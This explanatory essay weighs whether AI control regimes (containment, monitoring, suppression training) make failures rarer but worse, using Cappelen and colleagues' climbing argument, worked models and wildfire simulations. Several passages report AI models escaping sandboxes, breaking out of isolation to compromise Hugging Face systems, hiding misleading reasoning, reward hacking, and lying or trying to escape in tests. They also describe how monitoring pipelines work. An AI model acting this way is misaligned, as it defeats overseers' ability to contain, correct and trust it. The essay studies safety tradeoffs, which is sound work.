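# Whether tight control of AI systems makes failures rarer but more severe

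## What the claim says and how it could be true

To reduce harm, companies that develop advanced AI systems restrict what the systems can access, monitor what they do, and train them to misbehave less often. Critics argue that these measures also make the remaining failures more severe, so that failures become rarer but worse. Researchers have explored the same idea in forestry and hazardous industries. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) defend an extreme version of it, arguing that on certain assumptions, measures to make AI safe are "actively dangerous".

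The claim could mean that the failures that still happen under tight control are worse on average, or that control causes severe failures that would otherwise not have happened. The first can be true even if everyone is safer, because preventing mostly minor failures raises the average severity of those that remain.

### Language models, training and agents

Most of the AI systems at issue are built around a language model, a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well. The model answers a question by producing one token after another.

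Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose, for instance medical reports or examples of polite refusals. It adjusts the weights from the earlier training, so an ability learned then may remain even if the new behaviour hides it. Researchers have to test case by case whether it does.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from an exact check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct, or from people's ratings, and developers often train another model, called a reward model, to supply it. The score is always a stand-in for what the developer wants. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call human approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial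 behaviour". A model can therefore learn to earn high scores without doing what the task was for, which researchers call reward hacking.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, improves results on hard problems and gives overseers something to read. But training can change it like any other output.

An agent is a model connected by software to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. The software lets the model act, take in the result and act again with little human help. An agent may therefore delete files by mistake before anyone can step in, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has to pass through a person before it does damage.

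### The three parts of a control regime

A control regime is the combination of containment, monitoring and behaviour-suppressing training that a developer applies to an AI system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists nearly the same three components: security measures that limit what a system can access or affect, monitoring that detects worrying behaviour, and alignment, which there means making harmful or unauthorised actions less likely.

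Containment limits what a model can reach. For example, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live internet.

A monitor can be a person, a program or a second model that checks a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity for misconduct. In the system OpenAI describes, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who should pause the activity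 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Suppression is training that makes a model show a behaviour less often, whether or not it removes the behaviour's cause. OpenAI's example is a better reward model that recognises unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task and discourages it during reinforcement learning.

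These measures act at different points in a failure. Containment lets an attempt go ahead but limits what it can affect, monitoring tries to interrupt it, and suppression is meant to prevent it. Only suppression changes the model, so the worry about hidden misbehaviour is mainly about suppression. The mix of measures also changes over a model's life, so "tight control" can mean different things for the same model at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasises containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment when outsiders use it.

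### Four quantities and two claims

Severity is the harm done by one failure, which is separate from how often failures happen. A phrase like "worse failures" doesn't distinguish between four quantities: the number of failures, their average severity, the total harm (the number times the average), and the number of severe failures.

The weak claim is that the average remaining failure is worse under tight control, even if severe failures do not increase. The strong claim is that tight control makes severe failures more frequent or larger than they would be without it.

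Suppose that an uncontrolled system produces 990 minor failures in a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and 10 severe ones, each doing 100. Total harm is 1,990 units, or about 2 per failure. The developer then introduces controls that stop 99% of the minor failures and half of the severe ones. About 10 minor and 5 severe failures remain, and their average harm is about 34 units, seventeen times what it was, so the weak claim is true. But nobody is worse off, and total harm has dropped to about 510 units, a quarter of the old figure.

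The table sets this case beside some others.

| Case | Minor failures | Severe failures | Total harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 990 | 10 | 1,990 | 2.0 |
| Control stops 99% of minor, 50% of severe | 9.9 | 5 | 510 | 34 |
| Control stops 50% of minor, 99% of severe | 495 | 0.1 | 505 | 1.0 |
| Control stops 99% of minor; severe failures rise by half | 9.9 | 15 | 1,510 | 61 |
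| Control stops 99% of minor; severe failures nearly double | 9.9 | 19.8 | 1,990 | 67 |

Average severity is a poor guide to safety. A regime aimed at severe failures and one that mostly catches trivial ones leave almost the same total harm (505 and 510), but average severity falls by half under the first and rises seventeenfold under the second.

Let *p* be the share of minor failures that get past control and *q* the share of severe ones. Average harm is then (990*p* + 1,000*q*) / (990*p* + 10*q*), which exceeds its old value whenever *q* is larger than *p*. Total harm is 990*p* + 1,000*q*, which cannot exceed 1,990 as long as neither share exceeds 1. The weak claim therefore requires only that control stop a smaller share of severe failures than of minor ones. The strong claim requires either *q* above 1, meaning more severe failures than with no control at all, or severe failures that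 each do more than 100 units of harm.

Even that need not make people worse off overall. If severe failures rise from 10 to 15, the strong claim is true, but total harm still falls by about a quarter because the regime has removed so many minor failures. Control raises total harm only when the number of severe failures passes 19.8, nearly double the original. If severe failures instead become larger and only five remain, each must do about 396 units of harm to bring the total back to its original level.

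This large margin depends on the assumption that a severe failure is only a hundred times as bad as a minor one. If a severe failure is *H* times as bad, the break-even number of severe failures is 10 + 980/*H*. This is 19.8 when *H* is 100, but only 10.1 when *H* is 10,000, so a single additional severe failure would then outweigh everything that control had prevented. People who worry about catastrophe therefore have reason to care about even a mild form of the strong claim, whereas someone concerned with everyday errors could accept much of it and still want the controls.

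### Six routes to worse failures

The simplest mechanism is selection, in which control stops small failures more easily than large ones, so those that remain are mostly large. The worked example assumes only this mechanism. There is some reason to expect it in AI, because developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and common failures supply more examples than rare ones. But selection can also run the other way and leave mostly minor failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff added new safeguards and replayed a small set of tasks in which a model had earlier taken actions it should not have. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

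Preventing small failures lets the conditions for a large one accumulate over time, as fuel does in a forest where crews put out every fire. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) separates this gradual effect from the immediate effect of selection. Access rights and unrepaired software weaknesses might accumulate around an AI agent in the same way, because nobody reviews them when nothing has gone wrong yet.

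Concealment occurs when training removes the visible signs of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead, which they list among the limits of current safeguards. Misconduct that a monitor would otherwise have stopped early may then continue until it is complete.

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems or safeguards fail together for the same reason. Developers layer safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss one attack in a hundred, both miss the same attack one time in ten thousand when they are independent, but may do so one time in a hundred when they share a blind spot. The damage spreads further in a tightly coupled system, where the parts affect one another quickly and leave little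 time to intervene.

Tight control could leave the people in charge with less practice and less warning, because small failures keep operators in training and show developers what to fix. The model in OpenAI's replay had earlier got round the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and shown other faults that the company's tests had not captured. Staff paused access and built new tests from those incidents, and improving the model on these tests made it behave more safely in use. They would have learned less from controls that quietly blocked the same behaviour. An attempt that a monitor stops can still serve as a warning if the monitor also logs and reports it. Practice is harder to preserve. Human overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and a long run of good behaviour seems likely to encourage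 it.

The last route is wider use of systems that seem safe. Suppose the controlled system in the worked example earns enough trust that people use it four times as much. It then produces 20 severe failures a year, and total harm comes to about 2,040, slightly more than the uncontrolled system caused. This happens even though each use causes, on average, about a quarter as much harm as a use of the uncontrolled system. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a possible parallel in aviation, where maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to worse crashes. They add that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this harm, and anyone defending wider use of AI could make the same reply.

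Selection is the only one of the six that can support no more than the weak claim, because it removes failures and adds none. Each of the other five can support the strong claim if a further condition holds: that something dangerous builds up, that hidden misconduct does more damage than visible misconduct would have, that the shared safeguard makes failures happen together when they would otherwise have happened separately, that the lost lessons mattered, or that use grows faster than the failure rate falls.

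### Evidence that would separate the claims

A rise in the average severity of recorded failures doesn't settle whether tight control makes failures more severe, because the average would also rise if minor failures dropped out of the record and the severe ones stayed the same. This can happen even when control has prevented nothing. If training merely hid nine in ten of the 990 minor failures, the record would show 99 minor and 10 severe failures, with an average harm of about 10, five times the true figure.

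The informative comparison is between a system's severe failures under tight control and its severe failures on the same work under looser control. Researchers have to set the threshold for "severe" beforehand and count failures both per task and in total, because wider use affects only the total. If severe failures were fewer and no larger under tight control, only the weak claim would be supported. The strong claim would gain support if they were more numerous or larger. OpenAI's replay is a small instance of this method, in which the safeguards changed, the tasks stayed roughly constant and the misses were graded by severity. The set was small, though, the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct, and a replay of old incidents cannot show whether a new kind of failure is building up elsewhere. To detect that, researchers would have to follow systems for long enough that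 such failures could build up.

Comparisons over time have a different weakness. Developers tighten control as models grow more capable, and more capable models can do more damage whatever the controls. OpenAI expects that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as tasks become longer and more complex. If the worst incident of one year is more severe than the worst of the year before, either the tighter control or the more capable model could be the cause. Single breaches are also hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were running with reduced safeguards for a security test when they broke out of isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode shows that containment can fail, but it provides little evidence about whether tight control made the failure worse.

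Small numbers also make the claim hard to test. In the worked example, anybody would notice the total count falling from 1,000 to 15, but severe failures fall only from 10 to 5. If severe failures occur independently, chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of about 4, so one year's figures could not establish that control had helped, let alone rule out that it had done some harm. Real data are scarcer still, and Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that structured safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind events directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more, and developers have no series of such cases to compare. Evidence about them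 has to come from milder failures, simulations, experiments on models and other industries, and in each case somebody has to argue that the pattern carries over.

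## The argument that postponing failure makes it worse

Cappelen and colleagues make one argument for the strong claim, and they are unusually explicit about its assumptions. They contend that safety measures only delay the first AI disaster, and that AI systems keep growing more powerful in the meantime, so the disaster is worse when it comes. The paper dates from 2024, and the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025 keeps its assumptions and conclusion. They offer the argument partly as a puzzle, since anyone who finds the conclusion absurd should be able to say which premise is false.

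### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall before she finishes a climb. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk, which would help her get higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, whereas a fall from far up could kill her. On these assumptions, the onlooker should refuse.

The argument about AI has the same structure, with four premises:

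1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safer. The second and third premises require only that outcomes get worse on average, so a lucky exception doesn't refute them. For example, a climber may fall from a great height onto pillows, and a more powerful AI may help to build better safeguards. The first premise, however, requires certainty.

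The authors set the threshold for a failure at 10,000 deaths or, in the climber's case, a fall that kills her. This threshold fits the story badly. The chalk was refused because an early fall would be minor, but a fall that only breaks bones is not a failure under this definition. Every fall that counts is fatal, so extra height doesn't make a failure worse. The authors acknowledge that a climber's injuries have a maximum, but reply that the harm from AI may not, since a system could do worse things to people than kill them.

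Under this definition, letting AI fail early would also mean accepting a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people because a later one would be worse, rather than tolerating chatbot errors to avoid a catastrophe. A lower threshold would make the first premise easy to accept, but AI systems have already had minor failures, so it would be too late to postpone the first one.

The authors exempt many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, locking doors and labelling medicines, because these do not obviously let the danger grow. They also do not object to ordinary efforts to limit damage, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless those efforts encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They leave nuclear safety as an open question. The argument therefore applies to an AI safety measure only if the measure allows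 systems to become more powerful before the first disaster, which may be true of some parts of a control regime and not others.

### A model of postponed failure

A simple illustrative model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose disasters arrive at a rate of λ per year. A disaster today would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm per disaster grows at a rate g. The dangerous period ends for good at a rate μ, perhaps because researchers solve the underlying problem or governments ban the technology.

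The probability density for a first disaster at time t, before the danger has ended, is λe^(−(λ+μ)t), and a disaster at that time does harm e^(gt). Integrating the product over all times gives the expected harm from the first disaster, which is λ/(λ + μ − g) if λ + μ exceeds g.

Tighter control lowers λ, which delays disaster. In this model, delay makes the disaster worse at rate g, but the danger may end first, which happens at rate μ. Tighter control therefore helps if μ exceeds g and hurts if μ is smaller. The table uses g = 0.1, or roughly 10% growth in harm each year.

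| Rate at which danger ends (μ) | Disaster rate (λ) | Chance of any disaster | Expected harm from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 91% | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 2.00 |

When μ is 0.2, cutting the disaster rate from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers expected harm from 0.83 to 0.67, but when μ is 0.05, the same cut raises expected harm from 1.11 to 1.33. If the danger never ends, μ is zero and a disaster is certain, as the first premise requires. In that case, any control short of perfect prevention makes the first disaster worse.

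So in this model, the certainty of a disaster is enough to conclude that control does harm, but it isn't necessary. With μ at 0.05 and λ at 0.2, there is a one-in-five chance that no disaster ever happens, and control still does harm. Nor does a high chance of disaster mean that control does harm. If μ is 0.2 and control lowers λ from 5 to 2, a disaster remains more than 90% likely, yet expected harm falls slightly, from 0.98 to 0.95. Whether control helps depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how soon it might end, and there are no good measurements of either.

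### Whether safety can outrun danger

The authors sort the replies to their argument into optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists deny that disaster is certain. The authors respond that expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. They say safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and they name three obstacles to this.

Bottlenecking means that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and power switches. This limits how reliable the measure can be, but it does not make failure certain. If the best possible safeguards left a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% over ten years and more than 99.9% over a thousand. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses the same three obstacles and considers a period of a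 few thousand years, over which almost any steady risk would end in disaster. The same is not true over a few decades.

The perfection barrier is the idea that safety gets harder and harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. For example, hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all. Similarly, when μ is 0.05 in the model, expected harm rises without limit as λ falls towards 0.05, and only complete prevention reduces it to zero.

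That result depends on harm growing without limit, but human extinction might set a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 units of harm, the expected harm from the first disaster rises from 1.11 when λ is 0.5 to 2.80 when λ is 0.05, but falls to 0.36 when λ is 0.001. Control that prevents 90% of disasters therefore more than doubles this expected harm, while control that prevents over 99.3% of them reduces it. With such a ceiling, the argument counts against fairly good safety but not against excellent safety, so the main question is whether excellent safety is achievable.

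The equilibrium fluctuation argument is an objection to the hope that more capable AI will supply better safeguards. Even if safeguards and dangers grow together, the argument goes, the balance between them will vary, and a temporary lapse will eventually be disastrous. The likelihood of such a disaster again depends on how long the danger lasts, and also on whether lapses become rarer as researchers learn.

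Some formal models assume that safety research makes later disasters rarer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety knowledge scales down every later hazard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36, a figure that is assumed rather than measured. If disasters became rarer at that pace, each could become almost three times as harmful every year without raising the expected harm per year, provided that growing capability didn't also make disasters more frequent. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, for example because such a system, still under control, can help align its successors.

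The first premise is older than the climbing argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) proposed that every security system eventually fails, and predicted that AI failures would become more frequent and more severe as AI grew more capable. They listed sixteen failures since 1959, ten of them from 2015 and 2016. But far more AI was in use by then, so the list can't show that each system had become more likely to fail. They thought the safety field was badly short of money and researchers, and did not conclude that people should do less about safety.

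In later work, two of the three original authors also claim less than certainty. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that *AI Survival Stories* does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to lower the estimated probability that it succeeds. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't supply the first premise of the climbing argument. Someone who holds it would still have to compare μ with g before concluding that safety measures do harm.

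### Whether safer systems become more powerful ones

The comparison premise depends on what developers do with safer systems, and it has some support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human feedback has arguably been crucial to making AI reliably useful and therefore commercially successful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research can improve general capabilities as a side effect and so hasten the risks. *AI Survival Stories* adds that developers with a perfectly safe system would keep making it more powerful, and might give up a little control for a lot of power. Anthropic has made a related comparison to mountaineering guides.

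The analogy fits some control measures better than others. Training that makes a model dependable resembles chalk. Cutting a model off from the internet is more like keeping the climber near the ground, though it too may give a developer the confidence to build a stronger model. A pause in development fits worst, because the climber stops climbing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that safety research can continue during a pause, so λ could fall while g stayed close to zero.

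Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also suggest an indirect effect, in which AI that seems safe attracts funding and so speeds up the development of dangerous AI. In the model this means a higher g. When μ is 0.2, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.2 helps if g stays at 0.1, but does harm if the cut also pushes g above 0.16. This is only arithmetic, but it shows that apparent safety need not speed up AI development enormously to make the cut harmful.

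### The first disaster and the total harm

Holists accept that safety makes the first disaster worse but argue that people should care about the overall outcome. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can escape. One should obviously save the village, because although this raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, it lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000.

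The paper presents holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but its example undermines the getting-worse premise instead. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, as the comparison premise says, but a worse first disaster no longer means a worse world.

The model has the same weakness, because it leaves out every disaster after the first. If disasters keep arriving at the same rate and none of them ends the dangerous period, total expected harm over any fixed number of years is proportional to λ, so control always reduces it. With μ at 0.05, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the total over twenty years from about 17 units to 7, even though the expected harm from the first disaster in those years rises from 1.11 to 1.27. Counting only the first disaster makes sense only if no others follow, either because nobody survives it or because it persuades people to stop.

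The paper replies that a final catastrophe is not inevitable and that losing the village might lead to better protection for the town. With the example's numbers, sacrificing the village would save lives on average if it raised the town's chance of escape by more than one in fifteen. So an early disaster can in principle prevent greater harm later, but only if people learn enough from it.

The authors don't think that learning from failure rescues the case for safety. They consider the idea that a severe first failure teaches more than a mild one, which would favour postponing failure. The more familiar idea is that small early failures teach, which makes preventing them a drawback of safety. Their main answer is that if safety makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse. This assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, which people who appeal to learning deny. The authors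 add that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI, which is a better objection because it concerns how much learning would help. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that a severe first failure would end all climbing.

Other holists point to benefits, which the model also leaves out. Delaying a disaster by a year might mean another year of medical advances. The authors call this calculation speculative, because a powerful AI could create a horrific virus as well as cure cancer. Their caution is fair when the disaster is extinction, but less persuasive when it is 10,000 deaths, which large benefits might outweigh.

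### Reducing the damage

Mitigation aims to make a disaster less harmful when it comes. The authors argue that it faces the same obstacles, because it also depends on fallible people and because undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. They compare it to cancelling the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond, and point out that nothing brings back the dead. This is a good objection to repairing damage afterwards, but a weaker one to containment, which limits how far the damage can spread.

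They also argue that mitigation can make matters worse by making the timing of disasters less predictable. Because harm grows ever faster, the extra harm from a late disaster outweighs the harm avoided when one comes early. With g at 0.1, a disaster certain to come in year 10 does 2.7 units of harm, whereas one with an even chance of coming in year 0 or year 20 does 4.2 on average. But mitigation that also halved the harm of each disaster would lower this average to 2.1. Making disasters less harmful can also offset the effect of delay. When μ is 0.05 and control cuts λ from 0.5 to 0.2, reducing the harm of each disaster by a sixth is enough to cancel the increase in expected harm.

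The authors nearly concede this. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and let a falling climber slow herself down, and the authors accept that such handles "could be a great idea" even if she falls from higher up. Many control measures work this way. Containment, or a monitor that interrupts an attack halfway, can stop some disasters and make others smaller. The argument applies more strongly to measures that delay a disaster without limiting its size. Suppression is the most likely example, because it makes attempts rarer but doesn't limit the damage from a successful one.

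### Small failures as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* makes a version of the argument that relies on the loss of warnings and doesn't assume that failure is certain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety research has the hidden downside of making it less likely that an accident will lead to a ban, though they accept that the size of this effect is hard to estimate and that preventing a particular accident may still be right. They recommend preparing to turn accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban.

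Sterri and Skjelbred reply that preventing minor accidents also teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for an uncertain later benefit. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that an accident big enough to convince everyone might come too late. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

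Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they want people to make use of accidents, not to cause or allow them. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it also greatly weakens the case against control. If developers should still prevent accidents and merely prepare for those that happen anyway, the loss of warnings is a drawback of control but hardly a reason to loosen safeguards. *AI Survival Stories* goes further in one place, where it suggests that people who favour this strategy may have reason to prefer legal liability after accidents to licensing before release, because liability prevents fewer accidents.

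A warning's value depends on how people respond to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* judges possible events by whether they are likely, early enough, vivid, sudden, surprising, traceable to AI and apt to turn people against further AI development. It finds weaknesses in every case it considers. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, for example, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and governments might respond by using more AI to defend against the next one.

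The most technically serious events do not necessarily make the strongest impression. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but led to queues and panic buying. It became far better known than the 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. People may even respond less after a series of small failures, because they get used to them.

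Developers might learn from small failures even if the public doesn't. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is sceptical. It argues that NASA's engineers could trace the Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes, while AI companies just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare. This is too sweeping, since OpenAI's staff turned models' earlier misconduct into tests that helped to make a model safer in use. But a model can do better on such tests without its developers learning what caused the misconduct, so the lesson may not carry over to a new kind of failure.

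Competition is a further obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. Greater fear of disaster then barely changes the incentive to deploy first, unless the warning leads to liability rules or other measures that change what the competitors stand to gain. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, so it would be weaker in a market that several companies can share.

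There is now more reason to expect some warning before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that uneven capabilities and the possibility of gradual progress have weakened the old assumption that AI would seem fine until it caused a catastrophe. It also finds that almost nobody is working on how to respond to a warning.

Tight control doesn't necessarily remove such warnings, since a blocked attempt can still serve as one. Controlled scenarios might also provide convincing warnings, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to set them up as a research question. Getting people to act on warnings is harder. Models have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, the response was "a collective shrug", partly because the behaviour was infrequent and the scenarios were contrived.

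## Simulations of wildfires and power grids

The climbing argument assumes that danger grows while control postpones failure. In forests and power grids, preventing small failures may itself increase the danger. History is poor evidence of whether it does, because nobody can rerun a century without firefighting and compare the results. Simulations come close to this, since researchers can put the same forest or grid through the same events with and without control.

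### The same fires with and without firefighters

Most wildfires in the United States stay small because crews reach them early. According to Kreider and colleagues, crews contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 300 acres (about 121 hectares), and 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. These figures alone can't show how suppression (ecologists' term for firefighting) affects the fires that escape, because hardly any landscape goes entirely without it.

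Their simulation therefore starts 1,000 fires, each with its own date, wind and fuel moisture, and runs each one under five rules. Under one rule, nobody fights the fire. Under three others, crews arrive after four hours, two hours or one hour, and then keep fighting any fire that escapes their first attack. This later effort is less effective against more intense fires. Under the last rule, crews skip the first attack and concentrate on the more intense fires. The researchers repeated all this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, for a total of five million simulated fires, and then did the same for 25 amounts of fuel.

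In the model, when crews arrived within an hour (maximum suppression), the largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without firefighting. The share of each fire that burned at high severity also more than doubled. Fire ecologists use "severity" to mean the damage to plants and soil where a fire has burned, not the total harm the fire does. Average severity rose by about 0.2 on an index from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of climate change or 102 years of extra fuel would add.

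Total burned area was still lower with firefighting. Firefighting also could not make any simulated fire larger, because the model calculates how far a fire would have spread and then subtracts the share that crews stop. The remaining fires are worse on average because crews removed the milder ones, so the simulation supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

Kreider and colleagues call this immediate selection effect the suppression bias. They call the gradual accumulation of fuel the suppression paradox, because putting out a fire today makes later fires harder to put out. The simulation does not include the paradox, since each fire starts with a set amount of fuel regardless of what burned before.

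The paper suggests that this omission makes its estimate of the total effect conservative, which is reasonable for landscapes where fuel does build up. But the omission also means that the simulation provides no evidence for the paradox, the part that could support the strong claim. *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a Northern Rockies Fire Science Network brief for land managers, adds that the bias may raise average severity more than fuel accumulation does. If so, some of the damage that people blame on a century of accumulated fuel is due to this bias toward extreme fires.

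As the simulated climate dried, burned area grew by 5.0% a year under maximum suppression but by only 1.8% a year without firefighting. Growth was faster under suppression because crews stop nearly all fires in mild conditions and almost none in extreme ones. As conditions worsen, fires that crews would once have stopped escape them, and the burned area rises from a low base towards what would have burned without firefighting. Someone tracking failures over time under tight control of an AI system could easily mistake the same pattern for harm done by the control.

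Field evidence supports the idea that extreme fires are the ones that escape. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* examines firefighting in the southern Rocky Mountains from 2019 to 2023. Extreme conditions largely predicted whether a fire line held, while vegetation type explained little or nothing.

### Fighting the worst fires hardest

The direction of the bias depends on which fires the crews fight. Kreider and colleagues borrow two terms from taxation. Regressive suppression stops a larger share of mild fire than of intense fire, and most firefighting works this way because mild fires are easier to put out. Progressive suppression stops a larger share of intense fire and lets much of the mild fire burn. The table compares the results.

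| Simulated outcome | No firefighting | Maximum (regressive) suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire burning at high severity, relative to no firefighting | – | more than double | 15–17% lower |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel increases | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Progressive suppression thus left milder fires than no firefighting. This matches the case in the earlier count of minor and severe failures where control stops a larger share of the severe ones and average harm falls.

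Letting mild fires burn is also hard in practice. Some fires are too intense to stop under either approach, and drier conditions narrow the gap between those fires and the ones crews can safely ignore. People living nearby would have to put up with more frequent smoke, and many expect crews to put out every fire. Crews would also have to judge early whether a fire would stay mild.

Regos, Aquilué and colleagues (2014), in *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests*, estimated what not actively fighting fires in mild years might achieve in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain. Their model tracks how long ago each patch of land burned, which lets it simulate fuel building up and firefighters using recently burned land to stop a later fire. When crews fought mild-year fires hard, recently burned land saved 18–29% of the area that would otherwise have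 burned in years of dangerous weather. When crews didn't actively fight fires in mild years, it saved 22–50%.

The improvement required much more burning in mild years. The scenarios with the least effort against small fires allowed about 52,000 hectares to burn in a typical mild year, eight times the historical figure. According to the study, shifting fire out of the bad years takes a disproportionately large amount of burning in the mild ones. Small failures can therefore relieve stress on a system without being worth the damage they cause.

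### Whether fuel build-up explains the largest fires

Unlike the bias, the suppression paradox could make later fires larger than they would have been without firefighting. Whether it does depends on what limits large fires. Researchers at UCLA list fuel left by decades of fire suppression among the main causes of wildfires in many conifer forests, along with logging and the loss of Indigenous burning. They argue that shrubland, by contrast, always holds enough fuel for a large fire, so large fires there depend on whether something starts a fire during extreme winds.

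The history of southern California supports this distinction. In *Large, high-intensity fire events in Southern California shrublands*, Keeley and Zedler (2009) reviewed more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports and found that large, intense fires occurred well before modern firefighting. The number of fires over 10,000 hectares had not changed significantly in 130 years. Half of the region's eight fires of 50,000 hectares or more came in the last five of those years, but they burned through young and old vegetation alike, and Keeley and Zedler consider drought a plausible cause.

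Supporters of the accumulation view had argued that even the earliest large fires of the twentieth century resulted from firefighting. Keeley and Zedler checked two of them, from 1919 and 1932, and found too little earlier firefighting on that land to have altered the vegetation.

In most places, shrubland becomes only moderately more likely to burn as it ages. Across most shrubland districts of coastal central and southern California, the yearly chance of burning rises from about 2.4% twenty years after a fire to about 4.9% after sixty. In hot, dry winds, fire spreads through young growth as well as old. The chance rises much more steeply with age in one district near Santa Barbara, where such winds are weaker.

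Some of the contrary evidence comes from forests rather than shrubland. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* examines how often severe fire reached California's giant sequoia groves. At the 1910–2024 rate, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to that of all the groves. Estimates for the period before fire suppression range from 232 to 473 years. Severe fire has therefore been rarer since suppression began. But a 115-year average can hide a recent increase, and it measures the total area burned severely, not the size of individual fires.

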